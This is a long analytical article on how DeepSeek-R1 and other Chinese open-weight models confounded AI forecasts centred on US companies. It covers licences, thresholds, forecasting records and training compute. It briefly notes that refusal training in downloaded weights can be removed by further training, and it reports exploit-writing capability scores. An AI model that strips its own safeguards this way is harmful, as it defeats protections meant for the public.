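# DeepSeek-R1 and Chinese open-weight models as surprises for AI forecasts centred on US companies

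## Open-weight models and forecasts of dangerous capabilities

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model released on 20 January 2025 by the Chinese company DeepSeek, an arm of the hedge fund High-Flyer. DeepSeek (2025) announced that R1 performed on a par with o1, a leading model from the US company OpenAI, and let anyone download, run and change it. Within days, the chip maker Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history, according to Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) in *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University policy brief. They write that some analysts had followed DeepSeek closely, but the wider American debate "did not see the lab's success coming".

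Other Chinese developers, including Alibaba (the Qwen models), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM), followed with open models. Several of these came close to the frontier, meaning the best performance of any publicly available model at the time. This complicated US-centred forecasts, which are estimates of when AI will become dangerous based only on the leading US developers. Such a forecast can be right about those developers but fail to account for the model that causes harm.

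### Weights and what developers share

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. The program converts a text into numbers, combines these with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and calculates a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training means adjusting the weights until the predictions are good.

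DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek made R1, has 671 billion weights. DeepSeek (2024) trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. The programmer Simon Willison, in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-Base*, put the download at 687.9 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap external drive. Anyone who copies those files has the trained model without having paid to train it.

Outsiders can use a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, only through the developer's website, app or API (an interface through which other software sends requests). Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Fully open-source AI, in the strict sense, also includes the training data and code, so that an outsider could rebuild the model from scratch. Meinhardt and colleagues call that level of openness uncommon.

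Companies use the term "open-source" loosely. DeepSeek described R1 as "fully open-source", but *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race*, in the newsletter Second Thoughts, called that label incorrect for a release of weights. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, Moonshot went further with Kimi K3 in 2026 by also publishing code and training infrastructure, but it withheld the training datasets. This difference hardly matters for a forecast of harm, because people need the data to rebuild a model but can misuse it with only the weights.

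Licences vary as well. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, and expressly allowed distillation, the training of other models on R1's outputs. Willison (2026) reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that Moonshot required products using Kimi K2 to display the name "Kimi K2" if they had more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Such terms matter to companies but are unlikely to deter someone planning a crime.

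### Why nobody can recall a published model

A developer can switch off a closed model. Anthropic, for example, suspended access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 as the US government restricted the model to citizens, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. DeepSeek can do the same on its own service. In January 2025 its API customers reached R1 under the name "deepseek-reasoner". By April 2026 that name led to a newer model, and DeepSeek (2026) announced that it would stop working after 24 July. These changes did not affect the copies of R1 on other people's machines.

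Copies of open-weight models spread quickly, and nobody keeps a register of them. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and a day later nine providers were offering the model through the marketplace OpenRouter, according to Willison (2026) in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*. People also modify the models they download. In September 2025, modified versions of Chinese models made up 63% of all new modified models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. V3's licence is irrevocable, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek V3 emerges as China's most powerful open source language model*, so DeepSeek cannot legally withdraw permission to use it, and even a revocable licence would stop only the users who chose to comply.

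Many safeguards work only while the developer controls access to the model. A developer can monitor requests and ban accounts on its own service, but not when users run downloaded weights themselves. A downloaded model will still have been trained to refuse harmful requests, but users can weaken or remove this behaviour by training the model further.

Hardware is still an obstacle. The German site KIberblick, in *GLM-5.3* (2026), put the minimum for running Z.ai's next model at 217 gigabytes and called the hurdle brutal. That is too much for an ordinary laptop but not for a rented server. Developers also often publish smaller versions of their models, as DeepSeek did when it released six along with R1.

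### Reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI announced o1, the first prominent one, in September 2024. DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3 on problems whose answers a computer could check. R1 showed users its full chain of thought, whereas o1 showed only a short summary, and Second Thoughts gave this as one reason for the excitement about R1.

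The line between reasoning models and others was fairly clear in 2025. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* page describes the model as "reflex-grade" and "without long thinking", and the company released a separate reasoning model, K2 Thinking, some months later. In many newer models, reasoning is a setting. DeepSeek V4 has a thinking and a non-thinking mode, and Z.ai's documentation, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, lists two levels of effort and a switch that turns thinking off.

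A model can do more when the user lets it work for longer, which complicates any statement about its capabilities. On ExploitGym, a test of attacking software, GLM-5.3 scored 105 with two hours and 130 with six, according to Z.ai's own figures, which KIberblick reproduces. Whoever runs an open-weight model decides how long it works, so the higher score matters more to a forecaster.

### Thresholds and forecasts

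A dangerous capability threshold is a defined level of ability at which a model could enable serious harm. For example, it might be the point at which a model can guide someone with ordinary laboratory training through making a known pathogen, or can break into well-defended software without an expert's help. Several developers include such thresholds in their safety frameworks, which are published rules for testing models for dangerous capabilities and acting on the results.

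Whether an open-weight model has reached a dangerous capability can depend on how a forecast words its threshold. By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on CyberGym, a test of finding security holes, against 83.8 for Claude Fable 5 and 83.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both at turning holes into working attacks. An open-weight model could therefore pass a threshold for finding holes without passing one for exploiting them.

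Forecasting when models will cross a dangerous-capability threshold means giving a date, or better, a range of dates with probabilities, for a checkable claim. The claim has to specify the level of ability, the class of models that counts, and the test that will determine whether a model has reached that level.

The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) makes a forecast of this kind in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, though for general ability rather than a dangerous capability. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of dozens of tests into one score, and estimates when Chinese models will reach 161, the estimated score of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In July 2026, scaling01 extended the trend of the best Chinese models and projected that they would reach 161 on 7 March 2027, with a 90% band from 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027. The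 trend of Moonshot's models alone gave 23 December 2026. The two central dates cannot both be right, because Moonshot is a Chinese developer and the best Chinese models cannot reach 161 later than Moonshot's do. The forecast date therefore differs by about ten weeks depending on whether the forecaster fits one trend to the whole country or a separate trend to each company.

### Three events that a forecast can date

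"When will AI cross the threshold?" has at least three answers, and forecasts often leave open which one they give.

- The first crossing by any model, including one that only its developer's staff can use.
- The first crossing by a model that the public can use, whether closed or open.
- The first crossing by an open-weight model.

Anyone can use a model that anyone can download, so these dates may coincide but they never change order.

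A given level of general ability can reach a company's staff, the public and open-weight models at very different times. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, though scaling01 cautions that it may not have been the final one. Anthropic launched the model for selected partners on 7 April. Claude Fable 5, which is at about the same level with a score of 160 on the same index, reached the public on 9 June, three and a half months after staff first had access to Mythos Preview. No open-weight model had reached that level when scaling01 wrote, and the projections for Chinese models put that date around the turn of the year or later.

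The risks differ at each date. While a capable model exists only inside a company, the risks are theft, misuse by insiders and harm caused by the model itself. Public access through a closed service adds misuse by customers, but the developer can monitor for it and can withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 within a week of launch. After an open-weight release, the developer cannot withdraw the model, so defenders have to plan for the capability to remain available permanently.

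A US-centred forecast may do well on the first crossing by any model, so long as a US company gets there first. It gives no date for the open-weight crossing until the forecaster adds a lag:

date of open-weight crossing = date of first closed crossing + lag

The lag is the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach a given level of capability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists estimates from three to seven months, depending on the period and the skill. A forecast that adds this lag to the expected date for closed models also assumes that someone who can build such an open-weight model will choose to publish it.

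The events also differ in how well outsiders can observe them. Outsiders may learn of an internal crossing months later, from a document the company writes about itself. An open-weight release has a public date, but evidence of what the model can do may take longer to appear. On 29 October 2026, two months after GLM-5.3's weights became public, Epoch AI reported that the model could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack.

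### When the weights became public

The date on each line is the day on which outsiders could download the weights, which for several models is later than the launch.

- DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek): 25 December 2024. Willison found the base model's weights on Hugging Face a day before the official announcement.
- DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek): 20 January 2025, the day of the launch. The log of DeepSeek's Hugging Face page has the same date.
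- Qwen3 (Alibaba): 29 April 2025, when Alibaba (2025) released all eight models in the series.
- Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI): 11 July 2025, going by the "0711" in the model's version name.
- Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI): November 2025, according to the European Open Source AI Index.
- DeepSeek V4 (DeepSeek): 24 April 2026, as a preview in two sizes, on the day of the launch.
- GLM-5.2 (Z.ai): 16 June 2026, three days after paying subscribers got access.
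- Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI): 27 July 2026, eleven days after the launch.
- GLM-5.3 (Z.ai): 28 August 2026, two weeks after the launch.
- Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI): by 5 November 2026, the date of TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The service had opened on 23 October.

DeepSeek launched a model without its weights as early as November 2024. DeepLearning.AI's *Reasoning Revealed* reported that the company had put a smaller preview of R1 on the web, limited to 50 messages a day, and promised open weights without naming a date. But from June 2026 onwards, every release on the list has a gap between launch and weights, lasting between three days and about two weeks.

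The time between a model's launch and the release of its weights is short compared with the uncertainty in any forecast, but it is the developer's last chance to change its mind. Z.ai used this time to hold back GLM-5.3, which had become better at finding security holes than planned. The company said it wanted to harden the model first, and published it after the announced date. Moonshot promised in its launch page, the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, to release the weights of K3.1 Pro by 4 November, and they were out by the next day. When a developer launches a model and promises the weights for a later date, outside testers get a week or two with the model before the release becomes permanent.

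## What forecasters expected before DeepSeek-R1

An event surprises a forecaster to the extent that the forecaster thought it unlikely. Information theory puts a number on this. When someone gives an event the probability p and it then happens, their surprise in bits is

surprise = log₂(1 / p)

Surprise can be measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads. Suppose that in October 2024 one forecaster gave a 10% chance, and another 40%, that a Chinese company would publish an open-weight model about as good as o1 by the end of January 2025. R1's release would have surprised the first by 3.3 bits and the second by 1.3. If no such model had appeared, the surprise would have been 0.2 bits for the first and 0.7 for the second. A single event is therefore weak evidence of who forecasts well, and scores become informative only over many questions.

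Neither the stock market nor the public reaction measures surprise in this sense. Nvidia's shares fell sharply on 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek had published R1's weights and test scores. Investors were revising their guesses about future spending on chips, and even someone who had expected a strong Chinese model might have done that on learning how cheap it was. The public was astonished mostly because few people had thought about the question, and most had never given a probability that could be scored.

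R1 also combined several events, and the surprise of each adds to the total. A forecaster might have given a 50% chance that any open-weight model would match o1 by January, a 40% chance that such a model would be Chinese, and a 25% chance that the Chinese company would be DeepSeek. The combination then had a probability of 5%, or 4.3 bits of surprise, with 1 bit from the match, 1.3 from the country and 2 from the company. Which Chinese company it was hardly matters to a forecast of dangerous capabilities. Most forecasts recorded before R1 cover only one of the three events.

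### The record before January 2025

The forecast closest to R1 appeared in October 2024 in the State of AI Report, which investor Nathan Benaich ends each year with about ten predictions for the coming year. He predicted that an open-source alternative to OpenAI's o1, announced a month earlier, would surpass o1 across a range of benchmarks. Fortune (2024) printed the prediction on 15 October. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) records that Benaich's team later marked it as correct because of R1.

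The prediction was narrowly correct. State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* gives R1 79.8% against o1's 79.2% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school pupils, and 97.3% against 96.4% on MATH-500, another mathematics test. On SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs, R1 scored 49.2% and o1 48.9%. According to the same page, o1 kept an edge elsewhere. Benaich attached no probability to the prediction, but his record can serve as a rough substitute. By the team's own grading, State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 full hits among 69 predictions since 2018, or 48%. If that was his confidence in this one, R1 surprised him by about one bit. His prediction also did not specify which country the model would come from.

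The forecasting site Metaculus had hosted questions about Chinese developers since 2023. The broadest was *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023). Its 136 forecasters gave it 83%, and it resolved yes on 28 May 2024, a result that carried 0.3 bits of surprise. A narrower question resolved the same day. In *When will a Chinese AI Lab train a model* (Metaculus, 2023), forecasters predicted when a Chinese model would first be trained with at least 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations), about a tenth of the training compute behind OpenAI's GPT-4. Their median answer was 3 July 2024, five weeks too late, but the actual date was well within their middle range of 29 February to 5 November. The shared resolution date suggests that a lab could count as "frontier" by training a model with that much compute, in which case the 83% was a forecast about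 computing power more than about ability.

Forecasters on the same site were too pessimistic about the ability of Chinese models. Metaculus' *How many months after a Western actor trains a 1e26 FLOP model* (2023) asked how long a Chinese developer would take to follow. The median was 11.6 months, and the question is unresolved. The page also listed 20 February 2025 as the expected date for a Chinese model to beat GPT-4, released in March 2023, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A month before that date, DeepSeek had a model on a par with o1, which was far stronger than GPT-4. The forecasters seem to have judged correctly how fast Chinese companies would scale up computing power, but underestimated how capable the resulting models would be. The evidence is thin, since only 14 people answered each of the two compute questions.

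In the second half of 2024, traders on the play-money prediction market *Will China be competitive in the LLM race* gave a 29% chance that a Chinese model would tie or beat the leading model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google on a public leaderboard by the end of the year. R1 was released three weeks after that deadline, so it doesn't count towards the result. The wording was also ambiguous, and one trader asked whether beating Google alone would be enough.

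The reasons traders gave in *Will China be competitive in the LLM race* are more useful than the market price. Those who bet against China pointed to US restrictions on chips, Chinese companies' focus on their home market, and Google's and OpenAI's unreleased models. A trader on the other side noted that Chinese companies had built strong models with only H800s, the weaker Nvidia chips then sold to China. The same trader expected Alibaba to reach GPT-4's level by switching to a mixture of experts, a design in which the model uses only some of its weights for each token. The trader correctly predicted the method, which DeepSeek-V3 used, but named the wrong company and expected the model to be closed.

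Estimates of the lag between open and closed models also pointed to a later date. In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI compared the two, and its lead researcher, Ben Cottier, told TIME that the best open model matched closed ones "with a lag of about one year". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released that July, had taken about 16 months to match the first GPT-4.

This measurement has held up well. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a later calculation based on an index of many tests, puts DeepSeek-V3 9.8 months behind the first closed model at its level. But anyone who assumed the one-year lag would continue would have expected an open model to match o1-preview in September 2025, and R1 came out that January. The error was probably somewhat less than eight months, because R1 may not have been a full match. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* calls it the first really capable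 open reasoning model, but found that it did not fully catch up on WeirdML, the author's own benchmark.

Some executives had estimated a longer Chinese lag. Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, said in April 2024 that Chinese companies were about two years behind. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said in May that the US was two or three years ahead. By December, before R1's release, he was saying that China had caught up over the previous six months.

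### Predictions too vague to score

Several of the best-known statements about China had no date or no clear test. In *China-AI forecasts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, NathanBarnard (2024) thought it "very unlikely that China will be able to mount a meaningful challenge" in the race for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. Barnard argued from economic history that most countries that reach middle income stay there, because further growth depends on new companies working at or near the technological frontier, and these companies need the rule of law and protection from well-connected monopolies. Barnard counted only two non-democracies among the 53 rich countries and territories that are neither oil states nor microstates.

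R1 weakens the reasoning behind this forecast. Nationwide institutions may decide whether a country becomes rich, but one well-funded company with good engineers was enough to produce the model. R1 does not refute the forecast itself, because Barnard never defined what would count as a meaningful challenge.

Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding made a more cautious case in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, published in Foreign Affairs in June 2023. They argued that regulation in the US would not give China the lead, because Chinese developers trailed American ones and relied on their research. A country can rely on others' research and still follow closely, so R1 is a poor test of that argument.

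Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, took China more seriously than most forecasters did. In *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, he warned that it could catch up by stealing American methods and by building data centres and power plants faster than the United States. He was right to expect a serious competitor. But his warning was mainly about secrets leaking from American companies, and it gave readers little reason to watch for a Chinese company that would publish its own weights and methods.

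### Who admits to being wrong

After R1, a LessWrong user compiled earlier statements about China's AI prospects in *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* and accused the forum's members of confidently and consistently underestimating the country. In one, Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, saw "no appreciable risk from non-Western countries". In another, a user wrote that China had neither the resources for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level ability in all areas) nor any interest in competing with the US to build it.

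Leahy replied that the quotation came from a podcast two years earlier, when only American companies were stoking the race. He compared the charge to blaming the 2008 recession on someone who had said in 2006 that there was no recession. This is a fair defence of his statement as a description of the situation at the time, but it also means that the statement was no use as a forecast. Listeners who had planned around it had the same problem in 2025 whether Leahy had been wrong or out of date.

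A commenter called Garrison denied having made a bad prediction. He had written that a 793-page report to the US Congress offered no evidence that China was racing towards AGI, and he still saw none after R1. He argued that DeepSeek had not moved the frontier and that one company's ambitions are not those of a state. He conceded that part of a comment he had shared, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, had held up less well. Another commenter doubted that anyone had expected China to be unable to follow American AI closely.

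The two sides were arguing about different claims. R1 is weak evidence about whether the Chinese government wants a race to AGI or whether a Chinese company will get there first. It is strong evidence that a Chinese company can follow the frontier within months. Several forecasters had implied otherwise, including those who expected China to pass GPT-4 in February 2025. Following closely is enough to spread dangerous capabilities, because a company that reaches a threshold four months late and then publishes the weights makes the capability available to everyone, whatever its government's ambitions. So people who doubted a Chinese race to AGI can be right about that and still have missed what mattered for forecasting dangerous capabilities.

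### The case that R1 was on trend

R1 arguably should not have much surprised anyone who was paying attention. DeepSeek previewed it in November 2024, promising open weights, and published V3 in December, so by early January readers of those announcements had most of the information they needed to expect it. The physicist Steve Hsu, who had met investors and technologists in Beijing in 2024, said on his podcast that he found "quiet confidence" there that US chip controls would not stop China from training its models.

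How much R1 surprised someone therefore depends on when they last updated. A forecaster might reasonably have given the event 10% in October, 40% after the preview and 70% after V3. That person would have had half a bit of surprise on 20 January. The other 2.8 bits would have come earlier, from the preview and V3, which caused far less public excitement. On this view, forecasters went wrong more through inattention than through poor judgement. The Stanford brief's remark about analysts who had followed DeepSeek closely gives this view some support.

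The argument's weakness is that few people wrote such probabilities down. One commenter under *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* recalled having expected some unknown Chinese lab to do something great soon, "at least in my memory", and admitted that this was an awfully vague claim. People can easily remember a hunch as a forecast after the event. Benaich's prediction does count, because Fortune printed it three months in advance, and the Metaculus forecasts count too. They show that informed people considered a strong open model, or a strong Chinese lab, quite likely, but none of them put a high probability on a Chinese lab releasing a strong open model so soon after o1.

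### Forecasts made after R1

Some forecasters still doubted Chinese models after R1. During 2025, traders on *Will a Chinese-made AI beat o3's December score on Frontier Math* gave a 23% chance that a Chinese model would score above 25.2% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of the year. OpenAI had reported that score for its model o3 in December 2024. In effect, the traders expected China to trail by more than a year on this test, although their doubt may partly have reflected the rule that Epoch AI had to verify the result. A yes would have surprised them by 2.1 bits and a no by 0.4 bits.

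In October 2025, Benaich's team predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake the US on a major leaderboard. They marked this as a hit too, because in July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached first place on the WebDev board of Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. That grade is generous, because before the grading the team had written on their own page about the prediction, "A narrow subtask win does not clear the bar." WebDev covers only the building of web pages, and the team acknowledged that K3 did not lead overall, so the prediction failed by that standard.

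Other forecasts expected open models to catch up. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) fitted a straight line to the lag of open models, which had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and extended it until it reached zero. Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. The method was bound to fail eventually, because the same line extended slightly further would have open models reaching each level before any others.

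The forecasting group Sentinel showed its uncertainty more carefully. In April 2026 its forecasters expected, on average, that an open model would match the abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 15 December 2026, with a 90% range from May 2026 to May 2028. They later gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would reach 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Claude Fable 5's score, by March 2027. The outcome will carry 0.5 bits of surprise if a model does so and 1.9 bits if none does. A reader reasonably asked how the two forecasts fitted together, since the first concerns open models and the second Chinese ones, and a "Mythos-level" model need not score 160.

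In August 2026, Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said that at the current pace China could overtake the US at the frontier by the end of the year or in 2027, according to *中国AI发展速度有多快？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in the success of open models. Saying that China could take the lead is also a much stronger claim than saying it will stay a few months behind.

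### Underestimating China or underestimating AI

A forecaster can misjudge when a Chinese or open-weight model will reach a given capability level by being wrong about when the first closed model will reach it, or about how long others will take to follow. The predicted date is the sum of these two estimates, so its error is the sum of their errors.

The first kind of error was very common. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. These forecasts were about the best AI from any country, so they measure errors about AI progress in general rather than about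 China.

One of Todd's cases allows a rough comparison between the two errors. The research organisation METR measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. Most forecasters expected this to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but AI got there in April, eight months early. A forecaster who shared that expectation and added the one-year lag from late 2024 would have expected an open-weight model to reach three hours at the end of 2027. Adding four months, the current average lag on Epoch AI's index, to the actual date of April gives August 2026. The forecast would therefore be 16 months too late, eight because it underestimated AI progress in general and eight because it overestimated the lag.

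In mathematics, the error about general AI progress was far larger than any plausible error about the lag. Todd had forecast 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but models reached 94% in September 2026, more than three years early. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026 and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. Schmidt was one of the few who predicted the progress in mathematics, but he had misjudged China's position a year earlier, so skill at forecasting one does not guarantee skill at forecasting the other.

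At least one forecast was too fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI taking over coding and then becoming superintelligent during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by two of the scenario's creators, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026. Someone who relied on that scenario and also assumed a long Chinese lag would have made two errors in opposite directions, so their date for a Chinese model might have turned out right by luck.

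Forecasters who knew about OpenAI's closed model o1 were wrong almost entirely about how soon another developer would match it. For people who had not followed o1, R1 was also the first reasoning model they had seen, so part of what astonished them was progress an American company had made four months earlier.

### The argument behind US-centred forecasts

Few forecasters ever wrote out why watching the leading US developers should be enough. Their statements and silences fit an argument with six premises:

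1. Less computing power means weaker models, so US chip controls keep Chinese developers behind.
2. New training methods stay secret, so a developer that falls behind cannot simply copy the leader.
3. Open-weight models trail the best closed models by a year or more.
4. General test scores show dangerous capabilities, so a model that trails on general tests also trails in cyberattack or biology.
5. The strongest models will not be released as open weights, because their developers will want to sell access or will fear misuse.
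6. Developers will report dangerous capabilities themselves, so outsiders will learn when the first model crosses a threshold.

If all six hold, a forecaster can use US companies' disclosures to date the first crossing, and can count on at least another year before anyone can download a model with the same capability.

The premises about computing power and secrecy explain why a lag should exist. Without them, a measured lag of a year is no reason to expect one in the future. The fourth premise extends the lag from general ability to the capabilities that matter. The fifth matters even if the lag disappears, because a Chinese company that matched the frontier but kept its weights private would not start the spread of copies that nobody can recall. The sixth sets the date from which the year is counted. If it is wrong, part of the year of warning may pass before outsiders know that it has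 begun.

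## The assumption that less computing power means weaker models

US-centred forecasts rest on the assumption that a model's ability depends mainly on its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it. On this view, Chinese models must trail far behind American ones because US export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies can get. *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, described the American lead in computing power as conventional wisdom that R1 had called into question.

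The first two claims are largely true. The third doesn't follow, because developers get different amounts of ability out of each operation, and a company can be behind by weeks or by years.

### Effective compute

Researchers allow for differences in method with a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency compares how much computation a training method and a reference method need to reach the same performance. A method that needs half as many operations as the reference has an efficiency of 2. Adopting it helps a developer as much as doubling the computation used with the reference method.

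Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less*, written shortly after R1, estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold a year, though with great uncertainty. That figure covers only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, and later training adds further efficiency gains.

A forecast that counts only a company's chips leaves out how efficiently the company uses them. Efficiency is harder to account for because outsiders can estimate a company's chips in advance but usually learn about its efficiency only when the model comes out.

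### How much compute V3 took

DeepSeek made R1 from V3, so nearly all of R1's training compute went into V3. A standard approximation gives the amount:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For each token, the computer performs about two operations per weight to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the weight. "Active" matters here because V3, as a mixture of experts, uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for any one token. With 14.8 trillion tokens, the sum is

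6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Anyone who put in all 671 billion weights would get 6 × 10²⁵, which is 18 times too much.

The approximation leaves out some of the work, so the true figure is probably a little higher. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1 at 4 × 10²⁴ and o1 at 4 × 10²⁵, though it calls the o1 figure a speculative guess. If that guess is right, DeepSeek matched o1 with about a tenth of the compute.

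DeepSeek's own figures are consistent with each other. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.66 million chip hours for pre-training. To perform 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations in that time, each chip would have to average about 340 trillion per second, roughly a third of an Nvidia H800's rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic. That is an ordinary rate for a large training run, so the calculation gives no reason to suspect a hidden cluster.

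### Laws that count operations

Governments have used training compute to decide which AI models need closer oversight. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 covers models above 10²⁶ FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also used 10²⁶, but President Trump revoked the order on the day DeepSeek released R1.

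Training V3 took about a third of the computing power set as the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. If Epoch AI's guess about o1 is right, the European threshold would have covered o1 but not R1, although the two models had nearly the same scores on several tests. The American threshold would have covered neither. The AI Act lets the European Commission designate a model below the threshold, but an official has to notice the model first.

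Forecasts based on counting operations have the same limitation. For example, R1 did not help resolve the Metaculus question about how long a Chinese developer would take to follow a Western one past 10²⁶ FLOP.

A fixed compute threshold also becomes less effective over time. If efficiency triples each year, performance that once took 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP three years later. Lawmakers could lower the threshold every year, but it would then cover more and more models that are far from dangerous. Compute is still a useful first filter because developers know it before training starts, while test scores are available only afterwards.

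### What the $5.6 million and the $294,000 paid for

DeepSeek calculated both of its widely quoted cost figures by multiplying chip hours by an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour. The V3 report gives $5.576 million for training V3. A later version of the R1 paper gives $294,000 for the further training that turned V3 into R1.

| Stage | H800 chip hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
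| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero, R1's experimental predecessor | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips in about two months. Training R1-Zero took 198 hours on 512 of these chips, and training R1 took about 80 hours on the same number.

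The V3 report states that its figure excludes earlier research and test runs. The R1 total excludes experiments that DeepSeek ran on A100 chips with a smaller model of 30 billion weights. Neither total includes salaries or the cost of buying and housing chips. A company that does its own research needs chips all year, and renting 2,048 H800s for a year at $2 an hour each would cost about $36 million. Outside estimates for V3 range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*.

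Epoch AI found in *Keeping up with the GPTs* that two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs.

Which cost matters depends on the forecast. The full cost is the better guide to whether a new company could reach the frontier from scratch. For a company that already has the chips, the staff and a published method to follow, the cost of the final training run is closer to what it would have to spend, and many organisations could afford $6 million.

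### How people misread the price

In January 2025 many readers compared the $5.6 million figure for DeepSeek-V3 with a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Creative Strategies' *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3* said the two figures were not comparable because Altman never explained what his included. The comparison spread anyway. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) put V3's cost at one-fiftieth that of comparable models, and the CSIS commentary referred to "a small fraction of OpenAI's costs".

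GPT-4 took roughly 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, about six times as many as V3, while the gap in dollars was at least eighteenfold. Beyond the sixfold difference in operations, the remaining factor of about three comes from newer chips, faster low-precision arithmetic, lower rental prices and different bookkeeping.

The mistake recurred in September 2025 with the R1 figure. A typical headline was CTV News' *China’s DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explained that the $294,000 was in addition to the roughly $6 million for the base model.

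Investors also concluded that cheaper training would reduce demand for chips, which helps to explain the 17% fall in Nvidia's shares. *DeepSeek Debates*, by the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis, dismissed this reasoning. It pointed out that a month earlier the popular worry had been that progress was stalling. Now the worry was that progress was too fast, yet both were supposed to be bad for Nvidia.

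Epoch AI argued that better algorithms would raise spending on compute. Over the deep learning era, efficiency improved rapidly while that spending rose more than a thousandfold. DeepSeek published its methods, so leading American companies could use them too. The main ones also work in larger training runs, and a company with ten times as many chips can adopt them and get a better model for its money. Forecasters therefore have reason to doubt that V3 made chips unimportant.

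### Which gains were new

Some of V3's savings came from methods that DeepSeek had already tested in V2. One was its version of the mixture of experts, which divides the model into smaller parts than earlier designs did. Another was multi-head latent attention, which saves memory when people use the model by compressing what it stores about earlier tokens.

Several things in V3 were new, or new at that size:

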